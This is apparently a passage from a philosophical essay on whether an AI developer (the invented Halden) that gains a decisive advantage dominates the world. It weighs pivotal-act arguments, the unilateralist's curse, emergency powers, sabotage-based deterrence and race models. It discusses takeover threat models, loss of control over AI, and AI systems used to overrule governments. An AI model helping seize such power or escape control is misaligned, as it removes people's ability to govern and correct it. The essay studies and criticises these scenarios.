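Even a low yearly chance becomes serious if it lasts for decades. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year, independent of other years, that Halden will start giving orders. The chance that it does so within 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

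| Chance of interference each year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

These are the chances of at least one interference, but the loss of freedom also depends on what follows. If Halden's first order ended everyone's freedom for good, then at a 1% chance per year, people could expect to lose about 11 years of freedom out of the next 50. If Halden gave one small order and then no more, they would lose much less. Nobody knows the real yearly chance for any developer. A developer with a rival two weeks behind it would probably have a high chance of interfering in its first month.

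Republicans sometimes seem to think that probability is irrelevant, but Lovett and Pettit say this is a misunderstanding. They want people's protection to be as reliable as possible *if* a powerful person turns against them. They refuse only to count that person's mildness as protection. Two invented companies show where the disagreement lies:

| | Chance of wanting to interfere | Chance of succeeding if it tries | Overall chance |
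|---|---|---|---|
| Company with mild directors and no outside checks | 1 in 10,000 | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Company with ordinary directors and strong outside checks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If only the overall chance matters, people are equally free under both sets of directors. Pettit would say that the mild directors dominate everyone and that the ordinary directors largely do not. It's hard to prove either side right from the last column alone. But in practice someone has to estimate the figures in the other two columns. Inspectors can test whether a check works by trying to get round it. The mild directors' 1 in 10,000 is mostly their own claim about their characters, and it also covers successors whom nobody has met. So even someone who cares only about probability has a good reason to prefer the company with checks.

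### The coalition problem

A different objection is that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Simpson imagines three masters, any two of whom could control a slave together, though none could do it alone. If one master wants to control the slave and the other two are kind, the slave depends on both of them staying kind. Simpson argues that, by Pettit's standards, the slave is no better off if all three are kind, because only their goodwill still restrains them.

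Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system ranks lowest, who draws water from a village well shared with higher castes. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose all the villagers come to reject the caste system, and he stops worrying. Only their convictions have changed, and Pettit does not accept convictions as protection. Almost everyone is in a similar position, because a few neighbours acting together could overpower them.

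Pettit cannot easily dismiss groups that have not yet organised, because in his theory the people keep the state from dominating them by being able to rise against it together. Simpson argues that if the people have this power before they organise, they also have the power to crush any single person, and that if they lack it, the state dominates everybody.

Niko Kolodny has raised a related difficulty and proposed a test that republicans might use. Under this test, one person has another in their power if they would succeed in interfering once they decided to, with everyone else's intentions unchanged. None of the three kind masters has such power, since each would be acting alone. But Simpson points out that by the same test, holidaymakers on a beach can't save a drowning swimmer if reaching him takes a human chain, because none of them could do it alone. He therefore adds a test in which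 everyone in the group decides together, and by that test the three kind masters together do have power.

Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could successfully attack her if they worked together, but a random pair does not yet have the ability to do so. Both would have to want to attack her and know that the other wanted to, and they would need a plan that was obvious to both. Anyone who went round looking for a partner would run a considerable risk of exposure. Lovett and Pettit call a group that could act as soon as its members wished a *capable* team, and say that only capable teams dominate people. White customers in a southern café in the early twentieth century could be one, if they all knew that the rest would help throw out a black customer who refused to leave. The public can also be one, if people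 know that others will back them when they protest against an abusive government.

This answer works well for strangers in a park, but less well for the three masters, who know one another and could easily make a plan. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might reasonably fear the masters, but say that he fears the probability that they will become able to act together, which is not yet domination. A follower of Carter and Kramer might ask why probability should matter here and not in the case of a single kind master.

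The objection does little to help Halden either way. Halden is one organisation with a board, a chain of command and a system that follows instructions, so it needs no partner. It easily passes Kolodny's test, since the directors would succeed even if everyone else's intentions stayed the same. Even if the objection shows that people are always slightly at one another's mercy, it doesn't follow that being at Halden's mercy is no worse.

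People are safer when those who hold power over them need partners to use it. If each of Simpson's three masters has a 1% chance of turning cruel in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two turn cruel in the same year is about 0.03%. Over 50 years that chance is about 1.5%, compared with 39% for a single master who can act alone. The real protection would be weaker because cruelty spreads. Still, a mob needs many people to turn cruel together, whereas Halden's board might need only a majority at one meeting.

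Simpson himself concludes that freedom always depends partly on civic virtue, meaning that enough citizens behave decently. In a village, the good neighbours can stop a few bad ones. A decisive advantage would remove that safeguard, because even if everyone else tried, they could not stop Halden.

### A developer that does nothing

The remaining question is whether Halden's unused option already counts as control. Its directors have not overturned anyone's decision, but the colonel could have avoided doing that too. Suppose he surrounds the palace on Monday night, disarms the guards and asks the president to carry on as before. On Tuesday she signs the same papers she would have signed anyway. Most people would still call this a coup, because her signature now counts only as long as the colonel allows it.

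Carter and Kramer might reply that people call this a coup because colonels who surround palaces nearly always want something. That is probably part of the reason. But even if this colonel wants nothing, he has taken away the president's ability to refuse him, and he had no right to take it. Halden has done the same to the Norwegian parliament. Its members may also start to consider how Halden would react before they vote to tax its data centres, and Halden could then get its way without asking.

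A developer that deliberately builds an AI system with which it could impose any decision immediately, and keeps that ability, has seized power even if it never gives an order. This does not apply to a developer that would first have to win a two-year war to impose its decisions.

The directors might object that the nurse already lives at the mercy of governments with nuclear weapons, and few people would say that those governments have seized power over Nigeria. The comparison is partly fair, but nuclear states can destroy far more than they can control, and they have reason to fear one another. After its climb, Halden would have nobody to fear. And even if the nurse is already partly dominated, that is a poor reason for Halden to dominate the nurse completely.

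Carter and Kramer are more useful than Pettit on the separate question of how bad a silent seizure is. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of giving orders is much less dangerous than one with a 5% chance, though republicans would say that both dominate everyone. However freedom is defined, Halden also differs from Kramer's giant, who was born large. Halden made itself a giant and so created whatever risk its neighbours now live with.

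### "A dictator if you chose to"

The founders of OpenAI argued about unused power in 2017, when it was a small non-profit. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Elon Musk show that the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI says that they agreed that summer with Musk, who was its co-chair and an early funder, to set up a for-profit company, and that he then demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive.

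In mid-September Musk sent his colleagues a plan for the board that would let him appoint four directors, while Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to twelve members, or to sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

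On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final artificial general intelligence (AGI), but had shown during the talks that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They feared that he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed because the company would matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI. They objected to any arrangement in which Musk "could become a dictator if [he] chose to", when the founders could set up a different one that ruled this out.

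Part of this is a prediction that Musk would change his mind, which Carter and Kramer could accept as a reason for concern. The line about a dictator is closer to Pettit's view, because the objection is to what Musk would be *able* to do, whatever he intended. The details of his plan support them to some extent. A new director would have needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. If Musk had filled his four seats on a board of seven, at least three of the people he had chosen would have had to agree before the board could grow and his control could end.

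Musk replied the same afternoon that he'd had enough. He told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He used his power over the budget, saying he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. He resigned as co-chair the following February. In a separate account, OpenAI says that he had already withheld money in the middle of the talks and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered the salaries.

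Musk has a case too. He had proposed to give up his majority, and had written that if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose". The rule that made it hard to add directors would also have made it hard for him to remove any. He too worried about dictatorship, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* reports. His lawsuit claimed that OpenAI, after turning him down, became a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI denies betraying its mission, and its *The truth Elon left out* maintains that the talks failed because OpenAI would not give him absolute control. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website while it was trying to win a lawsuit.

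Sutskever and Brockman objected only to Musk having this power, not to OpenAI having it. In July Sutskever had written that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that with enough money it had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created. A board of sixteen would have protected the founders from Musk, but people outside the company would have had no more say over sixteen directors than over one. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in September that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because the thought seemed "so hubristic". They did agree with Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship if OpenAI did not get there first.

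## The argument that someone worse would do it first

Halden's directors could fear their rival as OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis, and more urgently, because the rival is only two weeks from starting its own climb. They would only have to claim that they are better rulers than the next company, not that they are good ones.

Set out in full, their argument is:

1. Somebody will soon obtain a decisive advantage, whatever Halden does.
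2. If it is not Halden, it will probably be somebody worse.
3. No cooperative route can prevent this in time.
4. It is permissible to take power over others if nothing else will keep it from somebody worse.
5. Halden may therefore act first.

Most people accept the fourth premise in small cases. The passenger who grabs the wheel of the bus has an even stronger case if a drunk was reaching for it. Hanson said something similar in 2008, allowing that a developer might feel forced to act. The first three premises are predictions, and Halden is a poor judge of them because it gains so much if they are true.

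Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a physicist who acted on a prediction of this kind. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and lead to a bomb of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on such a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

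### One act to stop the rest

The necessity argument is strongest when the developer doesn't want to govern anyone and wants only to perform a pivotal act, one that permanently stops others from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that the first developer of a sufficiently powerful AI would have to perform one.

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If all the large developers held back, they would only delay the danger, since weaker ones would get there eventually. He adds that a careful developer can't solve the problem by building something harmless, because that wouldn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

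His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power such an act would need. He also denies that there are any "weak" pivotal acts, meaning ones an AI could perform while too limited to be dangerous. The developer would therefore have to trust its AI with enough power to kill everybody.

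He can recommend such a gamble because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death. He writes that he would accept an AI that performed the act with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Anyone who shares his estimate of the alternative will not give much weight to objections about who holds political power, such as who sets Norwegian taxes.

A developer could in principle stop after its one act, but factories can make new chips, so someone would have to monitor the factories and intervene whenever anyone started again. If the developer does this itself, it has founded a world government, though perhaps one that enforces only one law.

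### When acting first lowers the risk

Suppose Halden's system would bring catastrophe with probability 0.20 if Halden acts. If it abstains, a rival gets there with probability *q*, and the rival's system would bring catastrophe with probability 0.40. The risk of abstaining is *q* × 0.40, so acting lowers the risk only if

0.40*q* > 0.20, which means *q* > 0.5

If the rival is twice as dangerous as Halden, abstaining is riskier than acting only if the rival is more likely than not to build the AI. If *q* is 0.25, abstaining carries a risk of 10%, half the risk of acting.

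This calculation applies to a developer that can act today. A developer still building its system can only enter a race, which it might lose. If Halden has a 60% chance of finishing first and the rival wins otherwise, the risk of racing is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 28%. Abstaining is then safer unless *q* is above 0.7.

Halden may also raise *q* by racing. Suppose *q* starts at 0.3 because the rival is short of money and its government is not very interested. If Halden never begins, the risk is 12%. But Halden does begin, which alarms the rival's investors and generals, and *q* rises to 0.8. When Halden must decide whether to finish, the risk is 32% if it stops and 20% if it finishes. The directors can truthfully say that finishing is now safer, but they largely created the emergency they cite, and they have still raised the risk from 12% to 20%.

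Even without a catastrophe, people would live under a ruler they never authorised. That is also true if the rival takes over, but Halden would certainly rule if it acted, while the rival might not if Halden abstained. Suppose people think unauthorised rule is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. Acting then has an expected harm of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1, or 0.28, while abstaining has one of *q* × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1), or 0.46*q*. For acting to be less harmful in expectation, *q* must now exceed 0.28 ÷ 0.46, which is about 61%.

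| How bad unauthorised rule is, compared with a catastrophe | Acting is better only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Not bad at all | 50% |
| A tenth as bad | 61% |
| A quarter as bad | 73% |
| Half as bad | 86% |

If the rival would rule much more cruelly than Halden, the thresholds fall again. But Halden supplies all these numbers itself. The rival has probably made the same calculation about Halden, in which case each company believes it must act first.

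### Critch's objection to planning it

Two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that no AI company should plan to shut down the others by force. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project run, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. Such a company would probably develop other startling capabilities first, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. They could then help regulate the technology, so the company would not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

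Critch is mainly concerned with the harm such a plan does before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people willing to attack the rest of the industry, and these people will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with one another. If they ever get the power, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Some will leave for other companies and take knowledge of the plan with them. Those companies will then fear for their property, and even for their staff's physical safety, and will take more risks to get that power first.

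All of this would raise *q*, and probably Halden's own figure of 0.20 as well, because people make more mistakes when they are frightened and rushed. Hanson warned in 2008 about developers who announce a takeover. Critch's point about departing employees extends the warning to developers who try to keep one secret.

He thinks humanity should develop some means of shutting down a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them. When he wrote, he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the view he was attacking.

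One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". This reader thought that people who favour pivotal acts know the United Nations exists but don't expect anyone to persuade it to care. The same reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action does harm. Another asked why a company with a safe AI couldn't protect people while leaving other projects alone, for instance by deploying vaccines against new viruses and threatening to retaliate against attackers. That reader later withdrew the comment, but the question is a good one, because Halden doesn't need to shut anybody down if defence works.

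In June 2022, Critch offered something closer to a plan in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He imagined an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part of it in their own territory. He thought a process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece and alarm fewer people, though he did not promise that it would succeed.

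Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected that Critch had described a world dictatorship in vaguer language. He said he had talked of burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary".

Yudkowsky is right that an immune system without enforcement would not stop anybody. But people can object to who does the enforcing as well as to how much force they use. A police officer and a bank robber may carry the same gun, and the difference is mostly that the officer is authorised to use it. Critch's process would involve asking each state to agree to what happens in its own territory, while a company that burned the world's chips would be acting without anyone's agreement.

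Others dispute whether a single act is what to look for. The discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* includes a challenge to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years, and the opposing view that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately takes major action. Both points may be correct, because many actors can take deliberate action without any one of them acting for everyone.

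### Whether cooperation is really closed off

People who think cooperation is hopeless usually have states in mind. They argue that if the United States stops, China will carry on, so neither can risk stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this reasoning with a mathematical model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts.

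The states' choices depend partly on the size of the leader's lead, how much winning is worth and how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires. The most important factor is how bad the states think it would be to lose control of the AI. Both will pause out of self-interest if they think it bad enough, and otherwise they race. Under some conditions each would pause if it could trust the other to, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

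A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why a selfish state might stop racing. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a pause 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Even for a state that is certain to win, a 15% chance of catastrophe makes racing worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is negative once *C* is above about 5.7. A government that took extinction seriously would surely think it more than six times as bad as victory is good.

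The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium at present, and that states might be unable to verify one. Their model is about what states want, but states that want a treaty may still need years to agree on it.

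Halden has six weeks, so the third premise may well be true by the time its directors appeal to it. But in the years before the climb, they could have warned governments, shared what they knew or joined others in calling for a halt. If they spent those years working quietly, they can't use the lack of time to cooperate as an excuse. And when two developers would each stop if they trusted the other, one that races because it doesn't expect cooperation gives its rival good reason to distrust it.

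### Five well-meaning developers

Suppose that five developers could each carry out a pivotal act, and that the act would in fact be a terrible mistake. All five care only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the act to be justified. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

With ten developers, the chance is about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, however sensible the others are. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this, but it took only one who thought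 the rabbits "could do little harm".

Real AI companies would not make their mistakes independently, because they hire from the same places and read the same research. If all five always erred together, the chance of a mistaken act would fall back to 10%, but their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than one company's opinion.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, account for probably being the most optimistic, or follow the group's decision even if they disagree. If four other developers could have acted and chose not to, a fifth should consider whether it has missed something.

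Halden could answer that it has no group to defer to because nobody else can act yet, but counting only those able to act is misleading. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people lack an ability because they thought it would be wrong to use and so never developed it. A vote that excluded them would favour the people who had been keenest to act. It might also exclude millions of people who would have to live with the result. Agreement among the five leading AI companies would therefore protect the world from one company's bad judgement without amounting to the world's consent.

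The paper includes an objection to its own principle. Much progress has come from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the objection to defend acting alone.

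A better reply, where power is concerned, is that neither Ellsberg nor a maverick scientist gains control over anyone. Ellsberg gave the public information and left them to decide what to do with it, and other scientists can refute a maverick colleague. Nobody could correct Halden afterwards, so the record of useful dissenters gives little support to a developer that wants to act for the whole world.

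### The case for a single enforcer

Some people who worry about the spread of AI use similar arithmetic to argue for concentrating power. They fear that AI will make some technologies, such as engineered diseases, offence-dominant, meaning that attack is far easier than defence. As the cost of training a given AI falls, more people will be able to make such a weapon. If each of them independently has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year, the yearly chance that at least one does is 1% with ten people and 63% with a thousand. They conclude that, since no defence would be good enough, someone has to keep the number of people with this ability small, which takes an authority strong enough to stop everybody else.

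Rulers who kept everyone in comfort would still dominate them, just as a kind master still dominates Pettit's slave. Those who accept this argument sometimes add that even slightly generous rulers could afford to provide that comfort, but this doesn't answer the objection about domination.

No one can rule out a cheap, catastrophic weapon that nobody can defend against, and the argument depends only on one such weapon being possible. That possibility is a serious reason to want some enforcement, but the enforcer does not have to be Halden, just as a town that needs a police force does not have to accept whichever resident owns the most guns. There might also be more than one enforcer. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although neither ruled the other. The enforcer could also be a joint project, or an authority that controls only a few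 dangerous uses of AI.

But if no joint project exists and Halden really is the only one able to act, it could at least promise that nobody will predictably regret having supported it or having failed to oppose it. That promise would still allow Halden to punish people who did not support it. A bystander who doesn't know which of two rival projects will win would then have reason to fear both. Halden should therefore also promise not to make threats.

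A sceptic might ask how Halden knows that one developer can settle the world's future, and whether other people would agree if they saw its evidence. Halden might reply that it doesn't need to know this in advance if it has good theoretical and experimental evidence that its AI is aligned. That reply addresses the danger of losing control of the AI, but an aligned AI can still carry out an unauthorised order.

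The promise about regret is also harder to keep than it seems. Many Norwegians would regret losing the right to govern themselves, however well Halden looked after them. To keep the promise, Halden would have to stop its rival and then leave every parliament as free as before.

### Emergency powers

Constitutions often allow someone to act without the usual permission in an emergency. In ancient Rome, for example, a consul could name a dictator in a crisis, on the Senate's advice. The dictator had a particular task and, by custom, no more than six months to complete it. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus left his farm to take the office, rescued a Roman army and went home about two weeks later. Julius Caesar accepted the same office for life in 44 BC, and the republic never recovered.

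Such powers usually come with five conditions, which Halden would find increasingly hard to meet:

| Condition | Could Halden meet it? |
|---|---|
| The danger is imminent | Yes, if its rival is two weeks from starting its own climb. No, if it was only predicting such a rival when it began years ago. |
| Nothing else would work | Perhaps in the sixth week, but not if Halden closed off the alternatives by working in secret. |
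| The response is in proportion | Disabling one data centre might be. The ability to overrule every government is not. |
| The power has a time limit | Not while Halden alone decides when time is up. |
| The power returns to its owners | Only if Halden destroys its advantage or gives others real control over it. |

The last two conditions conflict with the purpose of a pivotal act. Emergency power is acceptable largely because it ends, but a pivotal act works only if it is permanent. If Halden stops its rival and then destroys its own system, a third company may reach the same point a year later. If Halden keeps the system to stop the third company, the emergency never ends. Halden also can't simply give the power back, because nobody held such power before. It could resolve this conflict only by handing enforcement to an authority that other people control, and it would have to start arranging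 that before the emergency.

Unlike Halden, a Roman dictator also had to be appointed by someone else. The law provided for his office before the crisis, and other people decided that the crisis had come. Because his power was authorised, he was not seizing it. Halden would declare the emergency, choose the remedy and judge the results himself.

Someone could still argue that necessity supplies the missing authorisation. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger without assaulting him because she can reasonably assume he would consent, and humanity might likewise consent to being saved from Halden's rival. But the surgeon may assume consent only because her patient can't answer, whereas most people could answer and haven't been asked. The patient can also refuse further treatment and sue her once he wakes up, while humanity might not be able to refuse or challenge an AI that could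 dominate the world.

Necessity therefore does not rule out a seizure of power. Halden would still have gained control over other people, on purpose and without their authorisation. Pressure does not make the act less deliberate. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm still does so on purpose.

Necessity might still make the seizure right. If the rival's system really was about to kill everyone and nobody else could stop it, Halden would be justified in disabling the rival's data centre. If Halden believed this on good evidence and turned out to be wrong, as Rotblat came to think he had been about Germany, it would have an excuse but not a justification. The excuse would be much weaker if Halden's racing had created the danger.

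Either way, the defense covers only what the emergency requires. The passenger who grabbed the wheel was right to stop the bus, but that doesn't entitle him to keep driving it once the emergency is over. If Halden keeps its advantage after the danger has passed, it needs some other justification.

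## Declining to use the advantage, and making that credible

Halden's directors might next promise never to use their advantage, though they would keep it. The Norwegian parliament and the nurse in Lagos could then carry on as before. It is not obvious that Halden could keep this promise, or that anyone else should believe it.

### Whether doing nothing is possible

When Halden's six-week climb ends, its rival is two weeks from starting the same climb and eight weeks from finishing it. If Halden's system keeps doing research at a thousand times the old pace, it will make about another 154 years' worth of progress in those eight weeks, and the rival will never catch up. Halden therefore can't give up its advantage just by giving the system no orders. It also has to halt its own research, and if it does, the rival will catch up within eight weeks.

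Halden must then decide whether to use its advantage to stop the rival from catching up, or let a second company become as powerful as Halden and possibly more careless. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that doing nothing is also a choice, and he was right about cases like this one. If the rival's system kills people and Halden could easily have prevented it, Halden shares the blame.

But sharing the blame for an outcome is different from controlling people. A lifeguard who stays in his chair is partly to blame if a swimmer drowns, but he has not taken control of her. If Halden halts its research and lets the rival catch up, it may be negligent, but it is not seizing power. Halden also doesn't have to decide alone. It can't negotiate a treaty in eight weeks, but it can tell several governments what it has built and what its rival is about to build.

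### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it to form a singleton. He gives several reasons why people might not. They get less from each extra bit of wealth or territory, so a state would not normally risk everything it has for a 10% chance of ten times as much, even though the average outcome is the same. They follow moral rules instead of always maximising something. They may also be unsure that they have the advantage, find it hard to organise a takeover among themselves, or think its drawbacks too great.

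Bostrom's historical example is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. He thinks it may have had a decisive advantage then, or could have gained one by building more bombs and threatening to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who proposed threatening war. The American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, and when that failed, it let its monopoly lapse.

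The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. The bombs also had an effect without being used. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans flew in food and coal, but they also sent bombers to Britain of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima. Those particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, but they were meant to make Stalin worry that they could. Even so, the United States had not seized power over the world, because it would have had to win a terrible war before it could impose its decisions.

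Giving up an advantage can also be dangerous, as it was when the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). But a preventive war in 1947 would probably have killed millions of people, and the war Kennedy feared never came, so his estimate doesn't show that the United States should have attacked.

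Most of Bostrom's reasons for restraint would be weaker for Halden than they were for President Truman. After a hard takeoff, Halden would not be risking what it already has, and its system could work out how likely a takeover is to succeed. Halden would need few people to help, and it might not have to hurt anybody. The main remaining restraint would be the directors' consciences, which nobody outside the company can inspect.

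### When possession is a threat

Other governments can see roughly what a developer can do, but they have to guess what it wants. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem when the UN General Assembly asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Some states argued that merely possessing the weapons was an unlawful threat.

In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court did not go that far. It accepted that possessing nuclear weapons may justify inferring that a state is prepared to use them, and that deterrence works only if other states believe this. But whether possession amounts to an unlawful threat depends on whether the intended use would be directed against another state's territory or independence or, if meant as defence, would be unnecessary or disproportionate. The court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons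 when its own survival was at stake.

The opinion concerns states and the use of force, so it does not bind Halden. Its reasoning helps Halden a little, because an AI that can design medicines has more innocent uses than a warhead. It would not help a company that had announced a plan to overrule parliaments. But the court's test depends on the use the owner envisages, and a frightened government may have to act before it finds out what that use is.

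### Deterrence by sabotage

Such a government might try to wreck the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends an argument that Dan Hendrycks made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. The three expect that no great power would stay passive while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Other states would be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, and would depend on its goodwill to survive if it kept control. Those states would therefore threaten sabotage, from corrupting a training run to physically destroying equipment. Knowing this, no state would openly try for a monopoly. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

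This kind of deterrence works only under specific conditions. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states would have to announce clear red lines that others can monitor, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. They would also need the means and the will to act when somebody crossed one. The leading projects' security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while still letting foreign governments watch and sabotage the projects.

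Critics doubt the conditions hold. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the plan assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence fails if even one important decision-maker has not heard of it or does not believe in it. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build.

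In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the latest review of the debate, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less certain either way. They note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI had begun an intelligence explosion.

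It is more likely to see this in a two-year takeoff than in Halden's six weeks. If the threat works, it prevents a decisive advantage from arising, because a company can't impose whatever it likes when others can destroy its data centres. But the threat mainly protects states strong enough to make it. Nigeria may not be one of them, in which case the nurse would depend on foreign governments that hadn't consulted her either.

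In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different way to deter conflict, by making the AI industry more resilient. That could discourage saboteurs, but it could also make a dominant project harder to stop, so resilience is more reassuring when every country has it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that trying for the advantage is a mistake even for a selfish state. They start from what supporters of an American race to superintelligence already believe, which is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, the winner would have to overcome three dangers in turn:

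1. Rivals may attack before the project is finished. If spies can steal the work, rivals will keep pace and the race gains nothing. If they can't, rivals have more reason to attack.
2. The state may lose control of its AI. Only very rapid progress would produce a decisive advantage, and rapid progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control.
3. If the state keeps control, the few people who direct the AI will be as far above their own courts and parliament as they are above foreign armies.

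The third danger matters most for the promise not to use an advantage, because Halden's directors can promise only for themselves. AI Frontiers' shorter version of the argument warns that even benevolent first controllers would have created "a system ripe for abuse" by a corrupt official, a coup or a hacker.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, which for one of the two states are, on the reading their argument requires:

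| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Imperfect inspections would therefore be enough if they gave each side modest confidence that the other will hold back.

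The result depends heavily on the numbers. If a government thought that outrunning a rival who had held back was worth 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman also predict that a state would build superintelligence if it saw a 10% risk of losing control by doing so and a 20% chance that China would build it otherwise.

They concede that no realistic promise can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely on inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to need data centres too large to hide, but admit this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably make widely available hardware sufficient in the long run. Inspectors looking for new data centres might also miss Halden if it advanced using computers it already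 owned.

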